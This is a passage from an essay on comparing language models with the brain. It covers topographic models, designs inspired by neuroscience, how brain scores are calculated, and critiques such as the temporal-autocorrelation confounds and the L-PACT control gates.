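L_prediction is the usual next-token prediction error. L_spatial is smaller when nearby units on the grid have similar activity, and α sets the weight of this term. After training, the model has clusters of units that respond more strongly to certain kinds of words or sentences. Its designers compare these with clusters in human language areas.

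Setting α to zero, the obvious ablation, turns TopoLM back into an ordinary transformer, whose training doesn't reward similarity between neighbouring units. The clusters are therefore no evidence that language models organise themselves spatially as brains do. They are better evidence about the brain, because L_spatial rewards clustering without specifying which clusters should form. If the same groupings appear in the model and in people, a preference for similar neighbours may be enough to explain the human layout.

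A layout doesn't change a model's behaviour by itself. Someone could train an ordinary transformer and then arrange similar units next to each other on a grid. The map would show clusters, but the model would give exactly the same answers as before. TopoLM's spatial term might still affect what the units learn, since it acts during training. It also makes individual coordinates of the residual stream matter in a way they otherwise wouldn't, because rotating the stream would change which units resemble their neighbours. But a cluster that is active in two tasks is no better evidence of sharing than the same units scattered across the layer.

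### Neuroscience as a source of designs

HRM was a valuable invention even though its two-speed hierarchy is a poor explanation of why it works. It led directly to TRM, whose paper won the $50,000 first prize for papers in ARC Prize's 2025 competition. ARC Prize's review of the year (2025) presents "refinement loops" as the main thing its benchmark had demonstrated. A design can be worth using even if its inventors were wrong about why it works.

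Wang and colleagues took three principles from the brain for HRM: hierarchy, separate timescales and recurrent connections. Only recurrence made a large difference in every comparison. ARC Prize notes that HRM's outer loop resembles the Universal Transformer, an earlier model that also repeats its layers and learns when to stop. This makes the benefit of recurrence hard to credit entirely to the brain analogy, since someone could have started from that earlier model without knowing any neuroscience.

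Older architectures show the same mixture of biology and engineering. In the 1950s and 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges in one small part of the scene, and others that still respond when the edge moves a little. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network on this plan, and it became a model for the convolutional networks that later dominated computer vision. Those networks apply identical weights at every position in an image, so they don't have to learn to recognise an edge separately in each place. This is one of the most useful parts of the design, and it departs from the brain, because the visual cortex has no known way of copying synapses like this.

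DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing program learned partly by replaying stored experiences in random order. Its designers called this biologically inspired and pointed to the hippocampus, which replays recent activity during rest. But Long-Ji Lin had introduced the technique for robots in the early 1990s to make better use of limited experience. The case for Hebbian learning's influence is clearer. Kosowski and colleagues trace its influence on the "fast weights" of the 1980s and 1990s, which are connections that change while a network is working. They suggest that having so much changeable memory may help explain why transformers succeed.

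The brain is a sensible source of ideas because it learns a great deal from little data. Guan Wang, Sapient's chief executive, made a much stronger argument in a press release carried by ACN Newswire (2025), saying that nature has "already spent billions of years perfecting" the brain's architecture. But brains are made of cells that need energy, take up space and send signals slowly, so some features of their architecture may have evolved to solve problems that a computer doesn't have. We also can't judge how often borrowing from the brain works by looking at the known successes, because people remember convolutional networks and forget the brain-inspired designs that failed.

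## Predicting brain recordings from model activations

Researchers most often report similarities to the brain in models that were not designed to resemble it. They give the same text to people and to an ordinary language model, then calculate a brain score from the model's activations and the people's brain recordings. Claims that transformers process language as people do are usually based on this score.

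### How researchers calculate a brain score

Suppose people read a few hundred sentences in a scanner. For each sentence, researchers have a recording y from every small cube of brain tissue, and a vector a of activations from one layer of the model. They fit a separate linear regression for each cube:

ŷ = w·a + c

They choose the weights w and the constant c to minimise

Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖²

over the training sentences. The second term penalises large weights. Researchers need it because there are often more weights than sentences. GPT2-XL, a large version of GPT-2 that many of these studies use, has 1,600 coordinates in its residual stream, while one popular experiment has only 243 sentences. Without a penalty, the regression could fit the training sentences perfectly even if the activations were random. For the same reason, only predictions for held-out sentences count.

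Suppose the regression predicts responses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to four held-out sentences, and the recorded responses are 2, 1, 4 and 3. The correlation is 0.6. Even a perfect model could not reach 1, because recordings differ when the same person reads the same sentence twice. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that the noise allows, for instance from how well one person's recordings predict another's. If the ceiling is 0.8, the brain score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

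Raw correlations are much lower than scores divided by a ceiling. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) used a ceiling of 0.32, so the best model's score of 0.65 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21. Other researchers report the raw correlation or the share of variance explained, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare.

A brain score is therefore a kind of probe, with a brain recording in place of a property such as tense.

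### The case for a shared code

Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) made brain scores prominent by comparing 43 models on three sets of recordings. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, recount that GPT2-XL scored highest and, on one dataset, explained all the variation not attributable to noise. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT-2, may be optimised to predict the next word. Models with random weights also did surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the transformer's design makes its computations brain-like even before training.

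Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) make a more recent version of the argument in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*. A population code represents information as a pattern across many cells or units. Nastase and colleagues argue that brains and language models both use one such code for sounds, grammar and meaning together, and that both learn it from the statistics of language in context.

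One of the main examples uses Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text transformer, and about 100 hours of natural conversation recorded with electrodes in people's brains. Activations from the part of Whisper that processes sound best predicted activity in brain areas involved in hearing and articulating speech, while activations from the part that produces text best predicted activity in higher-level language areas. Both sets of activations predicted brain activity far better than lists of phonemes or parts of speech did.

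Nastase and colleagues state that predicting brain recordings from model activations doesn't by itself show that the brain has a similar architecture or algorithm. They defend a narrower claim, that both systems have arrived at the same representational format, a population code. This is plausible but not specific to transformers. They describe population codes as nearly ubiquitous in neuroscience, and any artificial network with wide layers could have one too. Two systems can also share a format without sharing any particular direction or circuit. The comparison is more useful as an argument against the theory they mainly oppose, that language requires explicit symbolic rules.

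### What simple features can predict

Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used, and found a problem with earlier studies, which had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random. The second sentence of a passage could be in the test set while the first and third were in the training set. Brain activity changes slowly, so recordings made a few seconds apart are similar whatever the person is reading. A regression could therefore predict the test recordings well just from which passage they came from.

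To measure the effect, researchers built a set of features that contained no language, only which passage a sentence belonged to and which sentences were close together in time. With random splits, these features predicted the recordings better than GPT2-XL in both experiments of the main dataset, and accounted for 82 and 63 per cent of the variation that GPT2-XL explained. Splitting the data so that each passage stayed together moved the middle layers from worst to best. With passages kept together, GPT2-XL did no better than chance on recordings of people listening to stories.

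Feghhi and colleagues kept passages together from then on and added simple features one group at a time. The table shows how much of the variation that GPT2-XL explained was also explained by these features.

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| Also word meanings, ignoring context | 81% | 90% |
| Also the sense of each word in context | 86% | 93% |
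| Also grammatical structure | 90% | 98% |

Sentence length and position accounted for at least 98 per cent of what GPT2-XL with random weights explained in the brain recordings. The researchers had added up the activations of all the tokens in each sentence. The model's nonlinear function makes the average activation positive, so longer sentences gave larger totals even without training. This undermines the main evidence that an untrained transformer is already brain-like.

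The result for trained models is less damaging, because word meanings are part of language, so a model and a brain that both represent them have something in common. But a table with one vector per word also represents them, without attention or any other processing of context. Feghhi and colleagues say that they did not analyse datasets with many hours of recordings per person, in which complex features might matter much more.

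Parra's control supports the view that the scores depend on language. He scored three transformers trained on protein sequences, using one of the experiments that Feghhi and colleagues had analysed. They scored 0.03 or less, while the weakest model trained on text scored 0.23. So training a transformer to fill in missing tokens is not enough to match the text models' scores. But a protein model has never learned what English words mean, so the comparison can't show whether the text models' advantage comes from anything beyond individual words. Parra also doesn't report whether his test sets kept passages together.

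### Context, prediction and compression

In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Each scan had nine runs of about ten minutes. To avoid the problem of random splits, the researchers always tested the regression on a complete run left out of the fitting. A multilingual version of BERT predicted activity in much the same brain regions in all three languages. The correlations were small, averaging no more than about 0.04 in any large brain network, but consistent across people.

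They then tested three explanations for the match. If a transformer's layers mirror the stages of processing in the brain, early layers should best predict areas that process sound, and later layers should best predict areas that process meaning. Yang and colleagues found no such progression. Most pairs of layers predicted most regions about equally well, even though the activations changed considerably from layer to layer.

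Word vectors that stay the same in every context predicted the brain recordings slightly better than BERT did in all three languages. If the match depended on context, BERT should have done better. Context still contributed something in English, where, in 46 of 416 brain regions, BERT's last layer explained variation that its input embeddings did not. The test may have understated this contribution, because BERT processed only one sentence at a time and the story is simple.

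Finally, the match might come from predicting words or compressing information. Yang and colleagues measured prediction by surprisal:

surprisal = −log P(word)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of one in a hundred has a surprisal of 4.6. The measure of compression was intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe the activations. Surprisal fell steadily through the twelve layers, while dimensionality peaked at the tenth. Neither matched the rise and fall of the brain scores.

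Yang and colleagues suggest that the scores mostly reflect information that persists from layer to layer. One possible reason is that each layer only adds to the residual stream, so much of a word's original embedding may still be readable in the final layer. A regression could then find word meanings in any layer, whatever that layer computes.

### Who did what to whom

Word order is a good way to separate the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words. Consider three sentences:

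- The lawyer thanked the doctor.
- The doctor thanked the lawyer.
- The doctor was thanked by the lawyer.

The first two contain the same words but describe different events, while the first and third describe the same event. A system that represents who did what to whom should treat the first and third as more alike than the first two, whereas a system that only adds up word meanings should treat the first two as almost identical.

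Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, designed 108 sentences to separate structure from word meaning. They scanned 30 people while they read the sentences, and compared activity in the brain's language areas with eight transformers and eleven other models of meaning. They checked whether the same pairs of sentences had similar activity in the model and in the brain, rather than fitting a regression. The transformers captured the effect of word order poorly.

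This agrees with earlier work on brain scores. Kauf and colleagues (2024) found in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* that a model's predictions of brain activity depended mainly on the meanings of the content words, and much less on word order or function words such as "the" and "by".

In *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, many individual attention heads carried the kind of information needed to tell the lawyer from the doctor, in some cases more clearly than people's similarity judgements did. The overall similarity between the models' activity patterns did not reflect this information, although people's judgements strongly did. A comparison based on a model's overall activity can therefore miss something that the model computes.

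### L-PACT and its four gates

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, proposed a much stricter test, called L-PACT. Jia applied it to recordings from electrodes in people watching films or listening to a podcast, and to recordings made by MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic field from outside the head. The models were six small transformers, from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B. To count as aligned with the brain, a model has to pass four gates:

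1. Its activations must predict held-out recordings better than simple features do, and better than every one of a set of severe controls.
2. Each part of the brain has a profile, which describes how closely its activity follows that of each other part. The model's own profile of similarity to those parts must resemble a brain profile more than any control's does.
3. Removing one ingredient from the activations, such as surprisal or the boundaries between phrases, must harm predictions of the matching brain signal more than predictions of other signals.
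4. The model's result must reach a set fraction of the agreement between brain recordings.

Each gate gives a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a failure, and the final result is the product

G = g₁ g₂ g₃ g₄ c ρ

where c is 1 if the result survives the severe controls and ρ is 1 if it holds across enough people and recording sessions. One failure makes G zero, however good the other results are.

The severe controls keep some properties of the activations and destroy others. One shifts the activations in time, so that they line up with the wrong words. Whatever the shifted activations still predict can't depend on what the person is hearing at that moment. Others use random numbers that change as slowly as the real activations, shuffle the order of the words, or swap the labels of the layers. The first gate depends on the difference

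Δ = s_model − max(s_simple, s_control 1, …, s_control 8)

If the model scores 0.05 and the time-shifted activations score 0.06, Δ is −0.01 and the model fails.

No comparison passed any gate, although many would have looked favourable under a looser rule.

| Gate | Comparisons | Looser rule | Favourable under the looser rule | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | 414 | Positive correlation | 35 | 0 |
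| Profile | 2,304 | Positive similarity | 1,224 | 0 |
| Removal | 4,320 | Prediction gets worse | 2,710 | 0 |
| Agreement between brains | 2,304 | At least a quarter of the ceiling | 809 | 0 |

Jia combined the results into 146 final comparisons and classed all of them as "control-explained".

Jia also ran positive controls to check that the test could be passed. Artificial data with a planted signal passed all four gates. The analysis could also detect when words began and, in two of the datasets, how loud the sound was. In the most relevant control, Jia replaced the model with a brain recording. For the people watching films, the profile from one recording session matched the profile from another in 744 of 864 comparisons.

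These controls have important gaps. Of the 146 final comparisons, 134 come from the MEG data, for which Jia did not report the test with a brain in place of the model. In the podcast data, one person's brain failed to match another's by the same overall standard, so a language model's failure there is weak evidence about how it differs from a brain. The planted signal had a correlation of 0.99, so detecting it doesn't show that L-PACT could detect effects as small as those in real recordings.

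The label "control-explained" is also misleading, because it implies that the models predicted brain activity and that the controls explained why. In 379 of the 414 predictive comparisons, the correlation wasn't positive, so there was little to explain. Yang and colleagues found small but reliable positive correlations in three languages. L-PACT mostly didn't reproduce this kind of result, so we can't use it to determine whether severe controls would explain those correlations. It may have failed to reproduce them because Jia used recordings and activations that had already been processed, which could have removed some of the signal.

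The rule is also harsh, because a small real advantage can easily lose to whichever of eight noisy controls happens to score highest. The later gates add little independent evidence, since the recorded reason for all 4,320 removal test failures was that nothing had passed the first gate. Few of the comparisons came from separate people or sessions, so the 146 failures amount to far fewer than 146 independent findings.

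Jia accepts most of these limits and doesn't claim that language models and brains are unrelated. Larger models might pass with better data. L-PACT is more convincing as a list of what a strong claim requires than as evidence against one. The time-shifted control is especially useful because anyone who calculates a brain score could easily add it.

### Scores during training

*From Language to Cognition* (2025), by AlKhamissi and other researchers at EPFL, MIT and Georgia Tech, examined how brain scores change as models improve. As Parra summarises the result, the match with the brain grows with model size but levels off at around a human level of linguistic competence. If brain scores measured how closely a model's language processing resembles ours, we might expect them to keep rising as models improve. In an article excerpted in Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?*, AlKhamissi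 said that the similarity is "probably" getting better, but that the researchers were not completely sure.

Other studies also find that a model's score does not always rise with its abilities. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 brain-scanning studies. In one, models trained on 100 million words had almost the same scores as models trained on billions, although the latter predicted text better. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) reports that scores rise and fall during training, in phases that coincide with changes in the model's internal activity and its performance on tasks. Much of what a model learns after its score levels off, possibly including most of its skill at arithmetic or programming, therefore has little effect on the score.

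Even the effect of model size is uncertain. López-Cardona and colleagues describe several studies in which larger models scored higher. But larger models also have longer activation vectors, which give the regression more predictors. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

Some researchers now train models on the recordings themselves. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, describes brain-tuning, in which researchers adjust a language model to bring its internal representations closer to brain activity recorded during a natural task. The results so far are mixed. López-Cardona and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on brain scans of people making moral judgements did not consistently improve either the model's brain scores or its moral reasoning.

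Like the experts trained to match brain networks, a brain-tuned model can't show that language models come to resemble brains on their own. Toneva makes the more modest proposal that researchers treat models as biologists treat laboratory animals, as systems to alter and observe, and acknowledges that nobody built them to explain the brain. Brain-tuning could also test whether the resemblance is useful. Researchers could tune one copy of a model on real recordings and another on recordings shifted in time, then compare the two on new tasks. If the first copy did better, that would show that something specific in the recordings had helped.

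### What a score says about a model's mechanism

A high brain score, with good controls, shows that a model's activations contain information also present in the recordings, and that a weighted sum can extract it. Comparisons between models can narrow down what that information is, as those with the protein models and the fixed word vectors did. This establishes something about what the model represents, but not how the model produces the information or whether it uses it.

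Researchers fit the regression weights for their analysis, and the model doesn't use them. The regression may therefore rely on directions that hardly affect the model's predictions, as the probe for true and false statements did in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could test this by removing the directions that best predict the brain recordings and checking whether this harms the model's text predictions more than removing random directions does.

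Brain scores are also a poor basis for comparing a model's units with biological neurons. Suppose we rotate the residual stream with a matrix R, so that every vector a becomes Ra. If the regression weights change from w to Rw, then

(Rw)·(Ra) = w·a and ‖Rw‖ = ‖w‖

The predictions and the penalty stay the same, so the score does too. (The score will change slightly if researchers first rescale each coordinate separately.) A brain score therefore can't detect the kind of rotation that removed the "plural unit" in the earlier example.

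*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) describes work that goes beyond correlation. Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to find sentences that would increase or suppress activity in people's language network. Success at this is better evidence than predicting existing recordings, because the researchers have to choose the sentences in advance. But the experiment changes what people read, not the model. It shows that the model predicts the brain's responses to sentences well, but it doesn't close the gap Guest and Martin criticised between predicting those responses and sharing a mechanism with the brain.

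### Why comprehension alone can't show sharing

Most brain-score experiments record people reading or listening. Two transformers could have identical activations whenever they process a story, but one could reuse its story-reading directions for arithmetic while the other has separate arithmetic directions that are inactive during stories. Recordings of people listening to *The Little Prince* would give both models the same brain score, even though only the first shares directions between the two tasks.

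Recording brain activity during a second task doesn't always help show what a model shares across tasks. Nastase and colleagues describe a study of pairs of epilepsy patients in conversation, in which GPT-2's activations predicted brain activity during both speaking and listening. These are different tasks for the patients, but they were the same task for GPT-2, which processed the same transcript either way. The result may be evidence that a brain uses similar representations to speak and to listen, but it can't be evidence of what GPT-2 shares between tasks.

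The overlap between languages that Yang and colleagues found has a similar limit. They fitted separate regressions for English, Mandarin and French, so each regression could have used different directions in the model and still predicted the same brain regions. A better design fits the regression in one language and tests it in another. According to Yang and colleagues, de Varda and colleagues (2025) found that predictions transfer between languages in this way. If the same weights work for both languages, the model must represent some of the same information along similar directions in each.

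The same design could be extended to tasks that differ more. Researchers could record people's brain activity as they read stories and solve sums, then fit the regression on one task and test it on the other. Accurate predictions would be evidence that the tasks share a pattern in both the brain and the model. Researchers interested only in the model could intervene on it directly, without brain recordings.
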